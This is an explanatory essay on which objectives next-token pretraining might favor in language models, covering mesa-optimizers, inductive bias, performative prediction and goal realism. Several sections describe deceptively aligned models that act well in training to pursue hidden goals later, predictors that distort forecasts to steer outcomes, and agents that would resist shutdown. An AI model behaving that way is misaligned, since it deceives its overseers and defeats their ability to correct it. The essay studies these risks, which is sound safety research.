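# Which objectives next-token training favors: simplicity, speed and counting arguments

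## What next-token training selects and what it leaves open

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting it so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can later turn into a chatbot or a coding agent.

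Some AI safety researchers suspect that pretraining alone could produce a network with an objective of its own, meaning an internal process that compares possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well by some standard. Nobody would have written down this standard, which would be a by-product of training the network only to predict the next token. It would depend on the details of training, beginning with the quantity that training minimizes.

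### The next-token loss

Take a text with T tokens, x₁ to x_T. The next-token loss is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Here is the sum for "The cat sat down", with whole words as tokens and made-up probabilities:

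| Actual next token | Model's probability | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/16 | 4 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 10 bits over four tokens, so the loss is 2.5 bits per token. If the model had given "down" a probability of 1/1024, that word would have added 10 bits instead of 1, and the loss would have been 4.75 bits per token.

The bits here measure the length of an actual message. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the standard result that the code with the shortest average length gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. Two people who both had this model could therefore send each other "The cat sat down" in about 10 bits, and a model that gave the sentence a higher probability would let them send it in fewer.

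On real text the loss cannot fall to zero, because the text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that "The cat sat" continues with "down" half the time, "up" a quarter of the time and "still" a quarter of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities averages 1.5 bits on the fourth word, and no model can do better. A model that gives each word one third averages about 1.58. The 1.5 is the entropy of the text. Training can shrink only the excess of 0.08, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out the general rule that the loss is the sum of these two terms.

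Gradient descent reduces the loss. A network's output depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers and start out random. The training software takes a small random batch of text, computes the loss on it, and calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. These rates together form the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. The procedure never checks how the network arrives at its probabilities.

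### What low loss leaves open

What training leaves open is easiest to see outside language. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described an image classifier trained to label blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. If the colors are swapped after training, a network that learned to classify by color gives the opposite answer from one that learned to classify by shape, though both were perfect in training. Hubinger says the network always turns out to have learned color.

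The example comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote more cautiously in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that networks "usually" go by color. Cotra also gave a reason why networks tend to keep the rule they find first. If gradient descent reaches the color rule first, that rule already classifies every training image correctly, so little pressure remains to find the shape rule. Nothing in the training data makes the color rule a mistake. People expect shape to matter because of assumptions they bring to the task.

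The loss formula for a language model leaves the same freedom, because it weights each opening stretch of text by how often it occurs. An opening that never occurs has zero weight, so a model can continue it in any way without changing its loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this on Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. They trained a model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. A prompt like "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but the model can still continue it so that the counts match. With ordinary training, the model did so 43.7% of the time. The researchers trained two more models with an extra signal, helpful in one case and harmful in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss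 but had very different success rates on the broken prompts, so the loss cannot explain the 43.7%.

Reizinger and colleagues have a second result that covers very rare prompts, so it avoids the objection that prompts of exactly zero probability are contrived. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They proved that, for text from a certain family of random processes, a model can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the true distribution and still lack this ability, provided the prompts are long enough. This existence proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find such a model, and in practice language models do learn in context.

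Two networks can give the same probabilities but compute them differently, and this freedom matters more for the question of internal objectives. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this mostly with models that fill in a masked word, on simplified datasets for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Among models at nearly the lowest possible loss, the larger ones and those trained for more steps did better on later tasks. The researchers also considered a look-up table that holds every correct probability. It has the lowest possible loss, but the internal features of trained networks were more useful for the later tasks than the correct probabilities.

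Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can generalize very differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on synthetic statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing angles between lines that join cities. They tested the models on problems that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, which the fine-tuning examples never did. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing a run by its pretraining loss would have helped little, because only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well.

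They also tried to repair two poor models by training them to match a good one. Matching the good model's next-token probabilities brought the outputs closer together but left test accuracy at the floor. Matching its internal representation raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. So the models differed in how they represented the cities, and their predictions on the pretraining text hardly showed this difference.

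These models are small and their data is artificial. Liu and colleagues pointed out that for real text, reaching the minimum of the loss is computationally very hard. A real base model always has some loss left to remove, and the pressure to reduce it might separate candidates that would tie at the minimum.

### Inductive bias and description length

Inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one solution when several fit the training data equally well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the factors other than the data that influence the solutions" that networks discover. These factors include the network's design, its starting weights, the rule for updating the weights, and any explicit penalty that developers add, for instance on large weights. In Hubinger's example, the inductive bias favors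 color.

Researchers most often invoke a bias toward simple solutions, although which kind of simplicity gradient descent favors is an empirical question. One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that prints the string and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row. A short loop prints them, and the only part of it that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A string of 10,000 coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the string itself, and fewer than one such string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

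A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference is at most a constant C, whatever the string. This is because a translator written in the first language, placed in front of the shortest program in the second, gives a program in the first. The same works in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer translator. The constant hardly matters for very long strings. For short ones, the choice of language can determine which strings count as simple, since, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out, for any string there is a machine on which that string has minimal complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the correct value for every string.

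Both difficulties also apply to objectives. A network that already represents a great deal about the world would need only a few extra bits to mark one of its concepts as the thing to pursue, and most arguments about simple objectives compare these extra bits. The network's design then determines the "language" for counting them, because it makes some things easier to express than others. Nobody has specified that language, and a difference of a few bits could reverse in a different one.

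### Learned optimizers and deceptive alignment

The modern form of the worry about internal objectives goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. A trained network that runs such a search is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer". Because the definition concerns a network's internal workings, good behavior on a task is not enough to show that the network meets it.

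Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a searcher because a general search method can have a short description. Suppose the training task is a single long maze. A list of every turn takes many bits, while a general method for solving mazes takes few. If training favors short descriptions, it could arrive at the general method even though memorizing one route would have been enough. A bias toward fast computation would work against this, because a searcher has to repeat its search each time it runs. They also suggest that training on text could favor searchers because people plan and pursue goals. A system that predicts people may need some machinery for reasoning about planning, which it could also use to make its own plans. In 2019 this was theory, and the paper gave no trained network as an example.

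A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the one its developers trained for. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at every exit. Its developers then give it larger mazes with the arrow in the middle. The model may fail. If it can still solve mazes, it may head for either the exit or the arrow, since either objective would explain its success on the small mazes. This is the same as the color-and-shape problem, except that a model that generalizes wrongly here can also pursue the wrong objective competently.

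Deceptive alignment is a special case. Here the model's objective is the arrow, and the model also has situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a model and how people train and use it. It works out that training will alter it if it goes for the arrow now, so it walks to the exit during training and turns to the arrow once nobody can correct it. A deceptively aligned model does well in training because doing so serves a different, longer-term goal. Ordinary falsehoods do not qualify. In his talk, Hubinger mentioned language models that write a common programming bug because their training text is full of it, even when they could in some sense write the correct code. These models do not make the error to serve a further goal. During training, a deceptively aligned model behaves like a model with the intended objective, so Hubinger turned to inductive biases to estimate which of them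 training would produce.

### High and low path dependence

How to reason about what an inductive bias will favor depends on path dependence, which the online forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process. If path dependence is low, runs with different seeds and slightly different settings end in essentially the same solution, so one can compare finished models by some fixed property, such as description length, and ignore how training got there. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early persists and shapes what it learns later, so training may favor a more complicated objective that formed first over a simpler one.

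These are the ends of a scale, and training processes may fall at different points on it. The evidence is mixed even for language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token probabilities of larger models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But models with similar probabilities can have quite different internals, as the city models showed, and an objective would be part of those internals.

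Suppose a base model contains a learned optimizer. Its objective might be only to predict accurately. It might instead be a quality that goes along with accurate prediction on the training text, such as plausibility, or an outcome in the world that accurate prediction helps bring about. In principle, any of these could lead to the same probabilities throughout the training text, and so to the same loss, in which case the loss alone would not determine which objective training produced.

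## Three kinds of objective a predictor might pursue

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a capable pretrained language model might be doing internally. Six involve an aim of some sort, and most of these aims fall into one of three kinds.

A model with a pure prediction objective aims only to give accurate probabilities for the next token. Suppose weather reports that begin "Tomorrow will be" continue with "wet" 70% of the time and "dry" 30% of the time. The model aims to assign those probabilities to the two words. Its objective doesn't favor wet over dry or depend on what readers do with the forecast.

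A data-tied proxy is an aim, such as grammatical correctness or plausibility, that correlates with good prediction on the training text but differs from it. If both "wet" and "dry" would complete a sentence grammatically, a model that pursued only grammatical correctness would have no reason to rate one above the other.

A world-outcome objective is a goal about how the world turns out, and prediction is at most a means to it. The standard example is a model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. This model might also answer 70% and 30%, if it expects accurate answers during training to help it make paperclips later.

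| Internal structure | Kind of objective |
|---|---|
| Agent that minimizes its next-token loss | Pure prediction |
| General inductor, which weighs every possible source of its data | Pure prediction |
| Predictive model of the world that tracks one fixed, physical source | Pure prediction |
| Agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy | Between pure prediction and world outcome |
| Agent that pursues a proxy such as grammatical correctness | Data-tied proxy |
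| Deceptive agent that tries to gain power in the world | World outcome |
| Loose collection of heuristics | None |
| Generative model of token transitions | None |
| Simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans | None of its own |

The long-run agent is hard to classify. Its objective is entirely about prediction, but it may give a poor answer now to get easier questions later, so it also has preferences about what happens in the world. Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model might even be deceptive.

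The human simulator can write in the voice of a person with strong goals without sharing those goals. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a similar contrast between two views of AI assistants. In one, the model has its own agency and plays the assistant only as a means to its own ends. In the other, it resembles a simulation engine that produces the assistant's probable behavior and has no purpose beyond that. A general inductor or a fixed-source predictor might also compute probabilities without comparing possible answers. Whether that counts as having an objective is a separate question.

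### What a model tracks and how it answers

Hubinger and colleagues compare these structures by what each one tracks and how it turns that into an output. Their word for what a model tracks is its "camera", meaning a mapping from states of the world to some quantity. For a language model the obvious camera is the whole chain that turns the world into training data: people write things, software collects and filters web pages, and more software splits the text into tokens. But a camera can be anything, and a paperclip maximizer's camera counts paperclips. They apply the analysis to five of the nine structures:

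| Structure | What its camera shows | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minimizer | The text in the training set, assuming that the model is in training | Picks the probabilities with the lowest expected loss |
| Long-run accuracy maximizer | The prompts it will get over a long period, with their correct continuations | Picks the overall policy with the best accuracy across all of them |
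| General inductor | Any data source that could have produced the text so far | Averages the sources' predictions, giving more weight to sources that fit better |
| Fixed-source predictor | One physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Reports what that process would probably show next |
| Deceptive agent | The quantity it wants to maximize | Picks the output that leads to the highest reading |

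The first row includes an assumption because a question a user asks after training does not belong to any training set. The loss minimizer treats the question as a training document and works out how that document would continue. A proxy objective fits the same scheme, although Hubinger and colleagues had already ruled it out. A predictor with this objective measures how grammatical the text is and favors the continuations that score highest.

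All five structures can give the same probabilities on the training text. A model that believes "wet" has a 70% chance pays an expected penalty of 0.88 bits if it reports 70%, and 1.10 bits if it reports 90%. Reporting 70% gives the lowest expected penalty, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its honest belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which a scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report always has the best expected score. The next-token loss is such a rule with its sign reversed. Honest reports are guaranteed to score best only when the report doesn't influence the outcome.

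### When the answer changes the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers see the figure and then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three figures that come true when the AI publishes them are 10%, 60% and 90%. An AI that only wants to report what it believes could publish any of them.

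An AI that minimizes its expected loss would publish 97% instead of 90%. Publishing 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.47 bits. Publishing 97% raises the probability of a run to about 94% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.36 bits, which is about as low as it can go. The 97% figure is slightly too high, but publishing it makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it. An AI whose goal was the bank's survival would publish about 1%, which lowers the probability of a run to 8%. An AI that aimed to write plausible newspaper prose would publish whatever figure such articles usually contain.

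Although the example is artificial, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where an honest report does not maximize the score. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to predictions, the best-scoring report almost never matches what the predictor believes, except possibly when that report is a probability of 0 or 1.

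Ordinary pretraining does not determine which of these policies a model would follow, because people wrote the text before the model made any predictions about it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such data gives a model no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give a reason to expect honest reporting. Both the honest reporter and the score maximizer must work out the probabilities, but the score maximizer also needs a further calculation that never changes its answer during training. If training favors simple solutions, it should leave that calculation out.

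Even an honest reporter would need some way to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor with no stake in the outcomes its answers bring about, which would estimate whether statements are true instead of imitating text. In this design, separate code makes such choices by explicit criteria that people can audit. A base model has no such code. A model has the most options when it recognizes that it is predicting its own output, because whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction.

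### When a wrong answer makes later text easier

A company asks a model every week to predict the text of its next sales report. An honest forecast this week would encourage the company to launch a new product, which would make its sales erratic and later reports harder to predict. A gloomy forecast would stop the launch and keep the reports predictable. With made-up numbers, the honest forecast leads to a loss of 1 bit now and 3 bits in each of the next 50 weeks, for a total of 151 bits. The gloomy forecast leads to a loss of 6 bits now and 1 bit in each of those weeks, for a total of 56. A model that maximizes long-run accuracy gives the gloomy forecast. A model that maximizes accuracy only on the current prediction gives the honest one, unless the forecast also affects the report it is predicting, as in the bank example.

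"Long-run accuracy" is ambiguous. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a model that maximizes its total accuracy over all the predictions it will ever make from one that minimizes its total inaccuracy. The first would do better by attracting a rapid stream of easy questions, and the second by avoiding questions altogether. These aims never conflict on a fixed training set, because the number of questions is fixed. Rubi and Johannes also describe a model that aims to have its past predictions look accurate in hindsight. Such a model would try to make an old forecast come true if it could, but it never gets the chance during pretraining.

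Pretraining on human-written text does not reward this kind of steering. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the training text already exists and does not depend on the model's predictions. The software supplies the actual next token whatever the model guessed, so a bad guess cannot make the rest of the document easier to predict. A network of limited size may still predict the current token slightly worse because it uses some of its computation to prepare for later ones, but this does not change the text that follows. The argument weakens when the training data includes text that models wrote, because the data may then depend on how the model behaves.

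*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* mentions that a base model that steers may be imitating people in its training text who steer, so steering alone would not show that the model has a world-outcome objective. A convincing test would have to find steering that imitation does not explain.

### When the prompt comes from after training

Suppose the training text ends in 2022 and a prompt opens with a news article dated 2050. If a model's fixed source is a set of websites up to 2022, the date must be false or fictional, and the model continues the article as a writer in 2022 would imagine the future. If the source is the same websites with no end date, the model tries to predict what they will publish in 2050. Both sources fit the training text equally well. A loss minimizer works out which training document could open this way, and it may also consider that its developers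 could later train it on newer text.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for evidence in a version of GPT-3.5. The model often labelled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had labelled the same excerpts authentic with earlier dates. This would fit a source with an end date, but the pattern was erratic. The model could label an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic when it was dated 2100, and it labelled a report of snow in New York authentic even though it was dated July. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, so the test is weak evidence about base models.

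A general inductor considers many possible sources for the text it observes. It multiplies each source's weight by the probability that the source gave to that text, as Bayes' rule requires. Two possible sources are "the internet" and "a simulation that copies the internet until 2022, after which its operators write whatever they like". Both give the same probability to every training document, so training doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the simulation started with enough weight, whoever might run such simulations could influence the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A predictor that always predicts the same physical source avoids it if it has the right source, because a simulated internet is a different source.

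They think the general inductor is probably the simplest way for a predictor to represent its camera, so the safer kind of predictor may take more bits to specify.

### Does training remove proxies?

Hubinger and colleagues cut their list from nine structures to five by keeping only those that could perform other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. They drop the collection of heuristics because predicting people should require some optimization. They drop the token-transition model and the human simulator because what people write depends on the world around them, so a good predictor must model that world. They drop the proxy because it should eventually predict worse than a model that aims at prediction itself. A model might have a proxy early in training, but they think prediction is simple enough that more training should be able to remove the difference between the proxy and prediction.

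This works well against crude proxies. A model whose only objective is grammar gives "wet" and "dry" 50% each and has an average loss of 1 bit, when 0.88 is possible. The excess of 0.12 bits recurs in every such sentence, so training would surely remove it.

Better proxies are harder to remove because the excess loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If the model gives "wet" a probability of 60% when the correct probability is 70%, the excess is about 0.03 bits. If it gives 69%, the excess is about 0.0003 bits. If the smaller error occurred once in a million tokens, it would add less than a billionth of a bit per token to the average loss. Each training batch gives a slightly different gradient, and training stops after a finite number of steps, so it could easily fail to remove an error this small.

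Some proxies don't increase the training loss, because they differ from prediction only where there is no training text. More training on the same data cannot remove these by lowering the loss. In the bank example, a predictor that aims to report honestly would give a different figure from one that aims to minimize expected loss, but the two would make the same predictions on every document that people wrote beforehand.

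Training can also close the gap without replacing the proxy. Suppose a model aims at plausible text and does badly on tables of random numbers, where a plausible-looking digit is no more likely than any other. Gradient descent could lower the loss by making the model aim at accurate prediction or by adding a special rule for tables. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the word "kludges" for collections of motivations that together produce the behavior training favors most. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the examples of an AI that writes the expected test answers directly into its code and one that flatters its user. Both works concern AI training in general, but a base model could acquire kludges too.

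The variety of pretraining text supports Hubinger and colleagues' position. An objective that favors the same outputs as accurate prediction across code, poetry, court records and forum arguments must be close to accurate prediction on those kinds of text, though it could still differ greatly on prompts unlike any of these.

### Lost accuracy or instrumental prediction

Of the five remaining structures, only the deceptive agent has a goal other than some form of prediction. Hubinger and colleagues think deception is the main way for an agent with such a goal to do well at next-token prediction. They argue that the agent either loses some accuracy by pursuing the wrong thing or predicts well only as a means of staying in the training process.

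No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, and an agent whose loss was a millionth of a bit per token higher would look no different from its competitors. This weakens the argument, which assumes that any drop in accuracy rules a model out.

A model that predicts well in order to stay in training needs a goal that extends beyond the current prediction, and enough situational awareness to know that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues think that pretraining gives only a weak incentive to develop this awareness, though they expect it to emerge eventually because understanding its own situation helps a model predict. In a comment on the forum version of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Jacob Pfau objected that the incentive should grow as developers filter their training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement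 learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

The dichotomy misses a third possibility. A model could pursue plausible text, or a patchwork of such aims, and predict all the training data as accurately as a model that aims at prediction. It would not be predicting as a means to anything, since it would have no plan about training and need not know that training exists. The dichotomy covers every case only if the earlier argument has already ruled out such proxies, and the loss cannot remove a proxy that does not increase it. Removing such a proxy takes some other pressure, such as a preference for short descriptions, because a patchwork of aims probably takes more bits to specify than the single aim of predicting the next token.

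## What it would mean for a pretrained model to have an objective

Sorting a model's possible objectives into kinds assumes that the model has one. Training produces billions of weights, none of them labeled "objective". Whether a base model has an objective depends partly on what the word means, and researchers use it in at least three ways.

A chess program, a thermostat, and a base model that continues a schemer's diary illustrate the differences. In the third case, the diarist is a bookkeeper who steals from an employer and writes every night about how to hide the theft from the auditor. The prompt contains a month of entries, and the model writes the next one.

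### Search over an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses the strictest meaning, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. A conventional chess program qualifies. Its objective is a formula, written in its code, that scores positions. The program searches through possible moves and replies, then plays the move that leads to the best score.

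A thermostat meets half of the definition. It stores a target temperature, which is an explicit standard, but it doesn't search for anything. It compares the room's temperature with the target and turns the boiler on or off.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the internal objective from a "behavioral objective", the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, because one can always say that its goal is to do what it does. They care more about the internal objective because it should make behavior coherent in new situations. Plants follow heuristics that evolution selected, whereas people also search for ways to get what they want, which leads them to do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. But they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

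The diary entry alone cannot show whether the base model meets this definition. If the model writes that the bookkeeper will move the money on Thursday, before the auditor arrives, the network may have compared several plans, or it may have completed a pattern familiar from crime fiction. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which happened, as they try to do in experiments on planning.

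### Goals that predict behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied goals to what an observer can predict. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An observer can trace the physical events in its circuits (the physical stance), follow its program on the assumption that it works as designed (the design stance), or assume that it will choose the most rational move given the goals of chess (the intentional stance). The best programs of the day were already too complex for the first two methods, so an opponent did better with the third. Dennett thought it was misguided to ask whether the computer "really" has desires, since the answer would not change the predictions.

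A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagined Martians who use physics alone to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order for 500 shares. They would still miss a real pattern, because countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order.

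Without some restriction, this test would attribute desires even to a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because describing it this way predicts nothing that we didn't already know. Saying that the thermostat wants the room warmer is only slightly more informative, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "desire" has little to do with heat. Dennett then imagines adding an eye that detects shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes it more informative to describe what it wants.

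The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a condition about unity. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors. What they have in common is the goal of getting food. With a thermostat, one simple mechanism already explains everything the supposed goal would.

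In the diary example, the intentional stance works well on the bookkeeper. Someone who wants money and fears the auditor will probably hide the ledger, and he or she will probably mention it in the next entry. The stance works less well on the network. If we say that the network wants to predict text accurately, we expect accurate predictions, but we would expect those anyway because developers trained it to make them, just as we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The claim would be informative only if it predicted something more, such as attempts to obtain text that is easier to predict.

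### Preferences that hold whatever the prompt

A writer who uses the name porby approaches the question from the other side, by defining what it would mean for a system to lack goals of the worrying kind. porby's *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* gives two conditions:

- The system cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. Its best description is an agent with consistent preferences that concern only how it maps inputs to outputs.
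- A random sample of its behavior has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimizer with preferences about the world that resist correction.

An example with two machines shows why porby needs both conditions. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. Both are in one box, with a switch that selects between them. The box meets the first condition because what it pursues depends on the switch, so it has no unconditional preference about the world. But it fails the second because a random switch setting selects DevilBot half the time.

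A language model's prompt is like a switch with a vast number of positions. porby imagines 10⁵⁰⁰ of them, only one of which gives DevilBot. The figure is only an illustration, and people don't choose prompts at random. porby acknowledges that the definition doesn't limit how easily someone could deliberately find a bad position.

An ordinary chess program plays to win from any position it receives, so its preference for winning is unconditional, though it concerns only the board. A base model can also play to win when the prompt is the record of a game between strong players, but that preference disappears if the next prompt is a recipe. Whether a thermostat has a fixed preference about temperature depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the dial counts as an input, the thermostat has no fixed preference, but gluing the dial at 20 degrees gives it one.

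A model with a pure prediction objective can be goal-agnostic even if it searches hard for the best probabilities, since its objective concerns only the answer it gives to each input. A model that maximizes its accuracy over the long run is not goal-agnostic, because its objective favors worlds in which it receives easy questions. A deceptively aligned model isn't goal-agnostic either, but its outputs on the training text could match those of a goal-agnostic model. Sampling a model's behavior is therefore a weak way to check porby's conditions. porby separately argues that next-token training tends to produce goal-agnostic models because the loss tightly constrains every output.

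### A model without goals and characters with them

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have plans, and rocks, which have none. The laws themselves have no goals. janus calls the model a "simulator" and the people and things in its text "simulacra". The network would continue the auditor's diary as readily as the bookkeeper's. It might also write that the bookkeeper is caught, because stories about embezzlers often end that way. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents pursuing any goals, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own abilities.

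The thesis assumes that the model's objective is prediction, but the model may not have an objective at all. janus considers the suggestion that GPT, the family of models that OpenAI trained on next-token prediction, is an agent that cares only about playing roles. We would expect such an agent to want easier text, to want to become better at predicting, and to resist being shut down. janus would find all of this very surprising in GPT, because pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering what happens next. janus regards a player behind the roles as an additional hypothesis with no evidence for it. This is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, but it is weaker as an argument that no such player exists, because pretraining also doesn't penalize these preferences if they never affect a prediction.

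In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a model need not resemble the people it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page's author could easily choose the primes first and multiply them. But the product comes first on the page, so the model has to factor it to predict what follows, which is very hard for large numbers. Predicting a text can therefore require more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays you and correctly guesses which mistakes you will make, without being as error-prone as you are. Similarly, the network might represent the flaw in the bookkeeper's plan and still write an entry in which the bookkeeper overlooks it.

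The argument doesn't establish that the network has aims of its own, although comparing it to an actress, who has a life outside the theater, suggests that it does. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the machinery behind a character can be more capable than the character and may work quite differently. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had described the training task and not the trained network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also warns against confusing these levels, since people are next-sensation predictors in the same sense that AIs are next-token predictors, and people evidently want other things too.

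Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop a view close to janus's. They compare a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters, or "personas", and argue that later training refines one of these into the Assistant that users talk to. By agency they mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They assume rather than show that base models have no agency of their own, describing this as the typical view and setting the contrary view aside in a footnote.

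They do report one test that compares a base model with the chatbot made from it. The prompt is a user's message that assigns one task if a coin lands heads and another if tails, and breaks off just before the result. In one version, heads leads to a probability problem about dice and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently gave the higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

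This is good evidence that the preference came from later training, but much weaker evidence about whether the base model has some other objective. The correct forecast for a fair coin is 50%, so a model with a pure prediction objective and a deceptively aligned model would both give that answer.

| Case | Searches over an explicit objective? | Does a goal help predict its behavior? | Does it have a preference that holds whatever the input? |
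|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only about the board |
| Thermostat | No, it has a target but no search | Very little | Only if the dial is fixed |
| Base model continuing the diary | Unknown without looking inside | Yes for the bookkeeper, doubtful for the network | No sign of one, since a new prompt brings new goals |

A model with no objective of its own can still do harm. If someone connected the base model to the company's bank account and let it act out the diary, the money could disappear. porby agrees that a strong predictor will produce disastrous sequences if people condition it to predict them.

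### Goal realism and goal reductionism

So far we have described a goal as either a component of the network or a pattern in its behavior. The choice between them is central to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on the AI Optimists blog. Belrose and Pope were responding to the argument that advanced AIs will probably be schemers, which pretend to share people's aims while pursuing different ones, because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme.

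Belrose and Pope think this argument depends on goal realism, the view that a goal is a real thing inside an AI that explains its behavior. They illustrate the view with a passage from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which he noted that some writers talk as though a model had a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". If you changed what was in the slot, the engine would smoothly start pursuing the new goal. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that activate in different contexts, and a goal is a convenient summary that people apply afterward to the resulting behavior.

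They count Dennett among the philosophers who hold some form of reductionism about goals. But Dennett also insisted that the patterns we describe as goals are objectively there, so a reductionist doesn't have to treat goals as fictions.

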